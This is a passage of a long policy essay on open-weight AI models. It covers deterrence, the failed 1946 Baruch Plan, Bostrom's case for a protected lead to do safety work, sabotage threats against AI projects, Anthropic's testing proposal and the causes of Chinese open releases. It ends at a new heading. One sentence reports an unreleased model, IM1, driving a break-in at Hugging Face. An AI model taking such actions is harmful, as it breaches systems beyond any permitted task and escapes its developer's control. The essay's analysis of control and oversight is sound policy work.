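The claim about wide possession is closer to deterrence. If the United States and China both have a model, neither can surprise the other with it, and each knows that the other could use it in return. But a country with ten times the computing capacity could run roughly ten times as many copies, so the same weights would not give both countries the same power. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether such a country would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. If it did, sharing a model could leave much of the military gap in place.

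The third claim, that restrictions drive AI out of sight, comes from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with countries that cannot train large models, for which open weights are one of the few ways to get a model they control. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western rules.

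As evidence he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent said their organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. These figures show that people evade bans on chips and chatbots, but not how many would evade a ban on downloadable models or whether governments would see less than they do now.

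Open weights let everyone study what a model can do, but nobody can see what all its users are doing with it. As Gomes acknowledges, somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with a cloud company. Openness may reassure a government worried about a rival's capabilities, but it will not reassure one worried about an anonymous attack.

Gomes wants to combine release with verification. New AI chips would include secure hardware that could prove, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. He accepts that older chips would remain outside it for years, and that restrictions can reduce real risks when a capability is extremely dangerous.

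His plan resembles the one from 1946, with chips in place of uranium. The resemblance is weaker once training is over, because every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone can copy a trained model for almost nothing and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

### What became of the 1946 plan

The United States put an international plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it, had made it much tougher than the consultants' plan. The consultants had relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs.

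*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes Bernard Baruch's changes to the US plan for international control of atomic energy. No country could use its Security Council veto in atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would give up secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Moscow responded by proposing that all atomic weapons be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any.

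In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957, as *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts.

The United States and the Soviet Union never tried openness, so it cannot be said to have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", since the two countries already distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Secrecy did not work well. The first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners and spurred the United States to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and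 more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Bohr had warned of such a race, though nobody can know whether his open world would have prevented it.

The negotiations do show how hard it is to agree on who opens up first. Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage before it gave up its own. Openness is also harder for some states than others, and Bohr himself acknowledged that it would require bigger changes from countries that had built new social systems in seclusion. China and the United States would probably have the same argument over AI, with Washington wanting to see inside Chinese laboratories and Beijing wanting limits on America's much larger supply of chips.

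The end of the Cold War is a more encouraging example. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, a scientific adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, with helping to end the nuclear arms race. Between 1986 and 1989 Velikhov helped open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny, including monitoring inside the country, though the Soviet Union did not give foreigners the weapons themselves. Gorbachev already wanted better relations, so the openness was partly a result of falling tension as well as a cause.

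Nuclear history also complicates the idea that secrecy is pointless because everyone will get a powerful technology eventually. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in less than four. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says this is mostly because governments decided that a bomb's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. AI is harder to turn down, because a government with no interest in cyberweapons may still want a model to run its tax office.

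### When possession does not deter

To deter a rival, a state must be able to strike back after an attack, not just have the same weapon. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to prioritize nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

Suppose two rival states download a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and each learns how to shut down the other's power grid. If both could still retaliate after an attack, both have a reason to hold back. But if the first attack could also disable the victim's military communications, whoever attacks first has the advantage. Releasing the model would then give two governments a reason to strike first, where previously only one had it. Defenders could use the same model to find the flaws, but they would have to repair them before an attack.

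Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish, which is harder once anyone can download the capability. Some who download it will have no territory or economy to threaten. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether advanced AI will upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread the power to destroy. If it mainly spreads that power, equality between Washington and Beijing will do little to protect either.

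Zaidi and Dafoe also note that once a country can reliably retaliate, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Two states with the same model today may therefore still race to build the next one.

A later model could undermine the nuclear deterrence that both sides rely on. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research into undersea sensing ten times faster, until missile submarines are no longer safely hidden. If a published model made this possible for everyone, the American and Chinese fleets would become vulnerable at the same time. Each government would then worry that the other might attack while its own submarines could still survive.

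## The argument that withholding models is the safer course

People who want to withhold powerful models agree with Katzke and Futerman that safety suffers when competitors are closely matched. They propose keeping one developer, or one group of countries, far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. They object to publishing weights and methods largely because it helps everyone else catch up.

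### Why openness tightens competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), when Google, Facebook and other leading developers still published much of their research. He judged several kinds of openness separately. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps governments prepare but may also make a race fiercer. He worried most about openness in science and source code.

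Even there, he expected openness to do more good than harm in the near term. He worried about the last stage of a race to build superintelligence. Developers usually differ in their algorithms, code, data and compute. If they all publish their algorithms and code, they differ only in data and compute, and more of them will be near the front.

Bostrom illustrates part of this with a model that he admits is unrealistically simple. Suppose an advanced AI needs k key ideas, and a lone researcher has probability p of finding each one in time. The researcher's chance of finding them all is pᵏ. A group of n researchers who share their work has a better chance of finding each idea, q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the group is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely to succeed. If p is 10 per cent and the group has ten members, q is about 65 per cent. If the AI needs three ideas and none has been published, the group is about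 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other people have already published two of the ideas, it is only about 6.5 times as likely. Openness therefore makes small teams more competitive, which is attractive in most industries but worrying if some of those teams are careless.

Bostrom hardly discusses weights in his paper. Publishing them narrows even the gap in compute, because anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training. Publishing methods helps developers less evenly, because those with the most chips benefit most. American companies might therefore keep part of their lead over China if they published their methods, while smaller laboratories everywhere moved closer to them.

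### Six months of safety work

A narrow lead matters because of what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. Some of this work may be possible only once the system exists. He imagines a developer that needs six months to design, build and test the controls after its AI is fully functional.

The table shows what this would mean for a leader twelve months ahead and for one three months ahead. Months run from the day the leader's system first works, and the rival is assumed to need six months for the same safety work.

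| Leader's lead | Leader finishes its safety work | Rival could launch without safety work | Rival could launch after safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| 3 months | Month 6 | Month 3 | Month 9 |

If a leader needs six months to learn how to control its AI, a twelve-month lead leaves it half a year to spare. With a three-month lead, it is only halfway through that work when a careless rival can launch, and it must either launch an AI it does not yet know how to control or let the rival go first.

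However, if the rival does the same safety work, even a leader only three months ahead still finishes first. A short lead is dangerous only when the leader cannot trust its rival to be careful, so a binding agreement that both sides will complete the work could replace a longer lead.

Rivals find it harder to trust one another as their number grows. If each rival has a 10 per cent chance of skipping the safety work, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will skip it is 19 per cent with two rivals and 65 per cent with ten. Bostrom also considers safety measures that permanently reduce an AI's performance, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. A developer with a large lead could accept that for a while, but one in a close race might be overtaken.

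Current leads look short by this standard. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months, which would just cover Bostrom's six months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, warn that the four-month figure probably understates the gap, because closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The figure also compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States.

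Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. He wanted export controls to create that lead, though he conceded that the attempt might be futile.

### Sabotage and stolen weights

A long lead may buy time for safety, but it also gives the rival a reason to attack, as Katzke and Futerman describe. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself writes that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

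Amodei does not think parity would be safe either. In an earlier essay quoted by 404 Media, he argued that if China and the United States had equally good AI, the balance might not last, because China could probably devote more talent and money to military uses. This argument counters the hope that two states with the same model will deter each other, but it does not reassure the state that is behind.

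Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build their plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* around the expectation that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The sabotage they expect ranges from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

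They therefore reject an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. The threat of sabotage would deter both sides from the most destabilising projects, while each kept using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces. The two governments would also share an interest in nonproliferation, which here means keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

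In Bostrom's argument, a leader that wants time for safety work has to keep its model from the rival state. Nonproliferation gives a different reason for withholding weights, which is to keep dangerous models from rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can still do this, though they doubt that a project could ever be secure against a superpower's spies. They do not oppose all open weights, but they draw a red line at publishing a model with the skills of an expert virologist, since its makers could never take it back from somebody who wanted to start a pandemic.

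Theft is a serious objection to the first reason and a weaker one to the second. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, they would wipe out most of the American lead in that model, although China would still need the chips to run it at scale. Beijing would have little reason to give the copy to terrorists, who might use it against China. A published model, by contrast, is available to both China and terrorists. Theft by a state could still lead to wider release if that state guarded its copy badly or published something built from it.

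The threat of sabotage also has problems as a source of stability. A state has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous, and a training run aimed at superintelligence may look much like a commercial one from outside. The state could attack a harmless project by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect projects and confirm that they respect agreed limits without revealing their secrets, but that would take cooperation the rivals do not yet have. The threat also weakens crisis stability, because it is credible only if each side would gain by sabotaging first when its rival came close to a decisive system.

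Publishing could weaken the threat of sabotage as well, since a government can disable a data centre but not thousands of downloaded copies, and published methods that save compute would make a dangerous project easier to hide. Someone who thinks fear of sabotage is keeping the peace therefore has a reason to oppose open release, even if the rival is bound to steal the model.

### What Anthropic asks for

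On 26 July 2026, the day before Moonshot published K3's weights, Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open models in a company statement. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on them to protect its business (The Next Web, 2026). Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

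His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may carry more of this risk than closed ones, because the developer can't easily monitor their use or withdraw them. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

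Anthropic instead supports three measures:

- Governments should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against smuggling. Amodei claims that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.
- They should crack down on distillation on an industrial scale, which Amodei says can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. In June Anthropic had told the US Senate that Alibaba was behind "the largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Quartz (2026).
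- They should require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether it is open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei's June essay proposes that independent testers examine models trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Developers would also have to protect their weights against theft.

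Technology companies that had signed the open letter against sweeping limits argued that broad access tends to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. He wants testing to settle such questions. He accepts that testing would have to cover the whole world, including China, and hopes Beijing might cooperate because a pandemic would threaten China too.

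Anthropic has a large financial stake in this argument because free models undercut the closed ones it sells. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories stand to benefit when governments scrutinise open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes that it suits a well-funded developer.

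The same tests could also affect hosted and open models differently. A company with a hosted model can pass partly because it filters requests and bans abusive users. Testers of an open model would have to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards, so a model might pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Anthropic does not ask for a ban on open weights, but a strict test could amount to one for the most capable models. That may be the right result if the danger is real, and it would also remove some of Anthropic's competition. But the argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, since Bostrom, who had no model to sell, made the case for a protected lead years earlier.

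### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

A developer with a year's lead does not have to spend any of that time on safety. It can use the year to get further ahead or to earn money, and its investors may insist that it does. In June 2026 a US executive order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the period had been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. If so, the dispute concerned two months of testing, well under the average gap between closed and open models.

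In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ties the time available for safety work to political and corporate will. With strong international cooperation, he imagines ten years of extensive safety work. Without that cooperation, a determined US government might secure a lead of one to three years to use for safety. A willing company acting alone might have two to nine months. In a company with little interest in safety, a small team would have to work with whatever compute it was given. The longest period comes from an international agreement, which does not require anyone to be far ahead.

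A model can also do harm while its developer is withholding it. OpenAI had not released IM1 when the model drove the break-in at Hugging Face. Bostrom himself gives two reasons to worry about closed development. Outsiders may notice dangers that a project's own staff have rationalised away, and a small group that alone controls superintelligence could impose its wishes on everyone else. He suggests that openness might be fairly harmless early on, since most of what developers publish would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, and that they could stop sharing later. But he also recognises that a promise to share means little if the developer can break it at the decisive moment.

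Defenders of a protected lead can answer that these are reasons to regulate the leader, and that mandatory testing would force it to spend some of its time on safety. This is a fair reply, because a government can much more easily impose a rule that delays its companies by six months when they are a year ahead than when they are three months ahead. But the case for withholding then depends on the government actually imposing the rule. If it doesn't, the public bears the risks of a concentrated technology without the extra caution.

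The lead may be hard to preserve with chip controls, Amodei's preferred means. If the flooding argument is right, these controls encourage Chinese laboratories to publish, and American companies that have to compete with free models may feel less able to spare six months.

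## Does exclusion cause release?

The flooding argument depends on the claim that American chip controls led Chinese companies to publish models they would otherwise have kept private. Just Security's *Open Source AI* makes this claim, arguing that limits on buying and using Western technology pushed China into open source, where it is better placed to influence the world's digital infrastructure. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but also with several others.

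### What the dates show

The table sets the main US controls beside some of the best-known Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues supply most of the model dates.

| Date | US controls | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| April 2023 | | Alibaba launches its first Qwen model |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, covering weaker chips and more countries | |
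| May 2024 | | DeepSeek publishes V2 |
| December 2024 | | DeepSeek publishes V3 |
| 13 January 2025 | Rule on chips and closed weights, which the government never enforced | |
| 20 January 2025 | | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| June 2025 | | Baidu publishes Ernie 4.5 |
| July 2025 | | Moonshot publishes K2 and Zhipu publishes GLM-4.5 |
| July 2026 | | Moonshot publishes K3 |
| 19 November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | |

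The sequence proves little, mainly because OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month after the first controls. Almost any Chinese rival to it was going to appear after October 2022, whether or not its developer published the weights.

The controls applied to every Chinese company, yet Moonshot and Baidu kept their main models closed until 2025. New controls also did not always lead to more open releases. The January 2025 rule came a week before R1, too late to have caused it, since DeepSeek had already published V3, the model it built R1 from.

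DeepSeek's history can't show whether exclusion causes release, because the company was founded in 2023 (Fortune, 2026), after the first controls, and so has no earlier behaviour to compare. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and it was publishing its models well before R1 made it famous.

The controls did affect how DeepSeek built R1. Kotasthane and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which are less capable than the H100s it could not freely buy, and that the shortage forced it to find more efficient designs. The shortage explains why R1 was cheap to train and run, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek released the model for free.

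Chinese companies were also never completely shut out. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The US Commerce Department now says that such renting has been illegal since 2023. The controls' effect on a company therefore depended on how many chips it could rent, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison even less useful.

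### What the developers say

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng explained why the company publishes its work. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work, and that contributing to open source earns respect. He thought any protection a company got from staying closed would be temporary, and said DeepSeek would not go closed as OpenAI and Mistral had. He also said that money had never been his problem and that bans on advanced chips were, but he did not give the bans as a reason for publishing.

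He came closest to linking the two subjects when he remarked that many Chinese chip projects struggle because they have no technical community around them and only second-hand information. If he is right, open research could help China's weak hardware industry.

A transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors leaked in July. He has not confirmed the recording, according to The Low Down, which translated part of the transcript. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says the leak reportedly made him so angry that he paused a funding round, which suggests that at least some of it is genuine. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which Liang says he sees no benefit in ByteDance keeping its model closed. He doesn't expect publication to hurt DeepSeek's revenue, because few others could run its models as cheaply.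 He even wants to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot do better.

Founders have reasons to give flattering accounts of themselves, since "We believe in sharing" will attract more young researchers than "we cannot compete any other way". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has been more candid. In 2024 he said that laggards publish to stir things up. He published K2 in July 2025, and the next month he described the choice as a mixture of belief and market tactics. He said openness did little to improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that might build a legal assistant on K2.

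That answer weakens one version of the flooding argument, in which a country short of chips publishes its models so that developers elsewhere will improve them. Yang saw the benefit mostly in distribution. In March 2026 he named another benefit, saying that hardware makers now often have to prove their products' performance on open models, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026).

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An efficient model is more useful to people who download it, so the controls may have made openness more attractive, but Moonshot still had to decide to publish.

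### Too little compute, or too many competitors?

Chip controls could most directly cause releases by leaving companies short of compute to serve customers. A company needs a fixed pool of chips for some months to train a model, but it needs more chips to serve the model as the number of users grows. If it cannot get them, it can publish the weights and let other companies run the model on their own hardware.

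Moonshot fits this explanation well, since it ran out of compute for K3 within days. Its licence lets it seek payment from the largest outside hosts, so it can earn money from chips it does not own. Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* calls compute the only limit on Moonshot's revenue growth, although Cathay is an investor and has reason to say that demand is strong.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation for China as a whole. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity for running models, and that older chips are good enough for much of the work. If a shortage were the main cause, companies with little compute would publish their models and those with plenty would keep theirs closed. But Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, publishes the most, while several smaller companies first tried to charge for closed models.

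Their argument works less well for Moonshot than for Alibaba. Spare chips in somebody else's data centre don't help a start-up that cannot afford them or cannot run its model on them, so a shortage of chips may still explain why Moonshot publishes its models. Alibaba has chips to rent out and a different reason to publish. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models create demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Its cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to September 2025, partly because developers were building on free Qwen models.

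Even for Moonshot, a shortage doesn't explain the timing. It was short of chips in 2024 too, when it kept its models closed. The change followed DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The Wire China (2025) reports that Moonshot lost momentum after that success and then began releasing its own models. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such changes partly to the success of open models with generous licences, which put pressure on other developers.

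This pressure had been building since May 2024, when DeepSeek priced V2 at about one yuan per million tokens. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. Once a good model costs almost nothing to use, a weaker competitor gives up little by publishing its own and may win some attention. Attention was scarce because there were so many models. Kotasthane and colleagues count 820 language models registered with China's internet regulator by early 2026.

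Domestic competition therefore explains the timing of the switches better than chip controls do, but it does not explain why DeepSeek was open from the start. Liang's account, which cites recruitment and reputation, may be the best available explanation, since DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates and had no famous product to attract them. Chip controls may also have contributed, because a company that cannot buy the best chips needs another way to attract researchers, but Liang does not say so.

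### Five factors, and what might end them

Kotasthane and colleagues, whose paper comes from the Takshashila Institution in India, explain Chinese openness with five factors:

- Chinese companies train models cheaply, through efficient designs and, allegedly, distillation, so they give away less than it seems.
- Successful releases bring China prestige and influence.
- Free models reduce what American companies can charge.
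- State-directed investment and cheap credit let Chinese companies absorb losses.
- Wider use of AI creates demand for things China sells, including cloud services, energy equipment and hardware.

A lack of chips is not one of the five factors, although it helped produce the efficient designs in the first. The factors also don't fit together well. If models are cheap to train, companies hardly need the state to absorb their losses, as the paper acknowledges. The evidence that free models hurt American companies is stronger than the evidence that Chinese companies publish them for that purpose. Liang told investors that companies wanting a large share of the profits would lose to those content with less. But he also said he did not want to be anyone's rival, and his price cuts affected Chinese competitors first.

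Kotasthane and colleagues call Chinese openness "overdetermined", meaning that it has more causes than it needs. If so, lifting the chip controls would not end it. They think it will last until it has served its purpose, and they set out three thresholds that China would have to cross before restrictions made sense:

1. The industry shrinks from hundreds of laboratories to between five and eight large companies, few enough for Beijing to coordinate. This is under way.
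2. Foreign developers come to depend on Chinese cloud services, so that they would start paying if the free models stopped. This is at an early stage.
3. Open models from other countries keep prices low without Chinese help, so that China gains little by publishing more. This has not happened yet.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from late 2028, and Chinese officials have already discussed limits with leading companies. This forecast makes their disagreement with the flooding argument testable. If exclusion causes release, Chinese companies should keep releasing open models for as long as the United States keeps the best chips from them, whereas if Kotasthane and colleagues are right, the companies could stop while the controls are still tight.

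### Beijing joins in

China's government was already promoting open-source collaboration in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first chip controls. But this support was mostly general encouragement, and Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct help from the state. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention.

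The controls had a clearer influence on China's diplomacy. The country's Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) and Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) both promote open-source AI and sharing across borders. The government contrasts this with America's export controls and closed models, which it says deny other countries a fair share of AI's benefits. A government can make that case far more easily when its own companies publish good models.

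By July 2026 China had built an institution around the idea. On 16 July, the day Moonshot announced K3, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. At the conference there, Xi Jinping called for open source and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that other parts of the government were more cautious than Xi. The planning ministry wants compliance systems to accompany open-source sharing, and the standards body has started work on rules for releasing and reusing open models. Beijing seems to have adopted a practice that companies had started for their own reasons, and it may now have more influence over whether they continue. For instance, a state AI fund invested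 in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, although Liang told the investors in that round that the government would not give him a cent.

### Companies that don't fit

Several American companies have published models without being short of chips. Meta, which has one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world, did most to make open-weight language models popular, with Llama in 2023. Many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Llama, so they had a successful American example to follow as well as American restrictions to get around. Nvidia, which designs the chips that everyone else is trying to buy, also publishes models. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo could therefore be a response to other companies' releases, but not to exclusion.

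Exclusion has not led every Chinese company to release its models. ByteDance has faced the same controls as everyone else in China and has kept its main model closed. Kai-Fu Lee said that Chinese companies share because they cannot win with closed models. But according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the company he founded, 01.AI, published one model to give back to Chinese developers while planning to make its money from closed ones.

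So exclusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for release. It could still make release more likely, which might help explain why Chinese companies have tended to publish their best models, while OpenAI and Google publish some models and sell access to better ones. In December 2025, 22 Chinese open models ranked above the best American open model on a popular leaderboard where users compare answers. Liang said DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs for its own customers.

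The most likely reason Chinese companies release their models is that they are behind. In the formal model of trailing teams, publishing can benefit a team that is behind, whatever the cause. Chip controls are one reason Chinese companies are behind, but Liang also mentioned lower investment and a later start on producing high-quality training data. Meta was behind OpenAI when it published Llama, though it faced no chip controls.

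Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that limited compute makes openness more attractive to Chinese companies but does not fully explain their openness. The evidence supports him. Export controls probably increased the number of strong Chinese models that anyone can download, but many would have appeared anyway.

### Chip designs, Huawei's software and training data

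If exclusion causes release in general, the pattern should appear in other layers too. One candidate is RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can carry out. Any company can design a chip around it without paying for a licence. According to Just Security, China has become increasingly influential in RISC-V and has developed open-source operating systems for computers and phones.

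RISC-V began at an American university, however, so Chinese companies were joining an existing open project. A company that adopts a shared standard so that nobody can cut off its access protects itself without flooding anyone else's market. An open standard also does not make chips easier to manufacture, and manufacturing is where the American controls do the most damage.

Huawei's software release looks more like flooding. Programmers use Nvidia's proprietary CUDA software to run AI on its chips. In August 2025 Huawei said it would open-source CANN, the equivalent software for its own Ascend chips. The United States had cut Huawei off from the best chip factories, and Huawei then opened software that it did control. But AMD, an American company with full access to those factories, also publishes most of its equivalent software. Both companies trail Nvidia and need programmers to switch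 from CUDA.

Exclusion does seem to push companies towards Chinese chips at this layer. Liang told investors that replacing Nvidia would be hard if he could buy its products normally, but that without them everyone has to use domestic chips. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. The evidence that controls make companies find substitutes is much stronger than the evidence that they make companies publish models.

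Training data also fits poorly with the idea that exclusion causes release. American chip controls don't stop Chinese companies from publishing data, and a policy of releasing everything the controls leave open would include it, but the companies rarely publish any. Liang said that data is almost half of a model, and that DeepSeek cannot afford as much high-quality labelling as its American competitors. Chinese companies seem to publish what wins them users and keep what would be expensive to replace.

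### A better test: the November 2026 rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 could provide better evidence than the earlier controls, because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs an American licence if they know the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid it by spreading its work across several.

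Chips already installed can also need a licence if a data centre starts renting them out in this way. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, which closes an obvious loophole. Some operators that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

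In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an education technology founder says that companies that only build applications are barely affected because few of them train their own models.

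Each explanation of Chinese openness implies something different about what should happen next.

| Explanation | What should follow the rule |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from chips | Moonshot and Alibaba become more open than companies with a steadier supply of chips, and ByteDance has more reason to publish its main model |
| Too little compute to serve customers | Moonshot publishes weights sooner after each launch and relies more on outside hosts, while companies with large clouds of their own change less |
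| Recruitment and reputation | Little changes, whatever a company's supply of chips |
| Domestic competition | Companies copy whichever Chinese competitor is winning, and feel less pressure to publish if weaker ones close down |
| Undercutting American companies | Companies publish while their models are good enough to win customers from American ones, and have less reason to if they fall far behind |
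| State policy | Companies open or close at about the same time, when Beijing changes its mind |

The share of its best models that a company publishes, and how long it waits to publish them, would measure its willingness to publish better than the number of releases. A company with fewer chips will finish fewer models, so it might publish less often while becoming more willing to publish. If Moonshot starts to wait less than the eleven days it took with K3, while DeepSeek's timing stays the same, the two explanations based on a chip shortage will look stronger.

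Even then, other changes will make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI have become better at blocking distillation, which is partly why Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule. Chan told VOA that efforts to block distillation mainly slow the later stages of training, which Chinese companies use to update existing models, while losing rented chips affects the huge initial training runs behind new flagships. Zhipu has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing, much smaller model. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may not arrive until around the middle of 2027.

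## Who gains when weights are released?

When a company publishes a model's weights, three groups receive them at once: the rival state, the people who defend banks, hospitals and power grids, and third parties who could never have trained such a model, from start-ups to criminals. How much each group gains depends on what it could have obtained anyway. A Chinese laboratory that already has an equally good model gains almost nothing by downloading an American one, while a gang with no other model gains everything that model can do.

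### What a release adds

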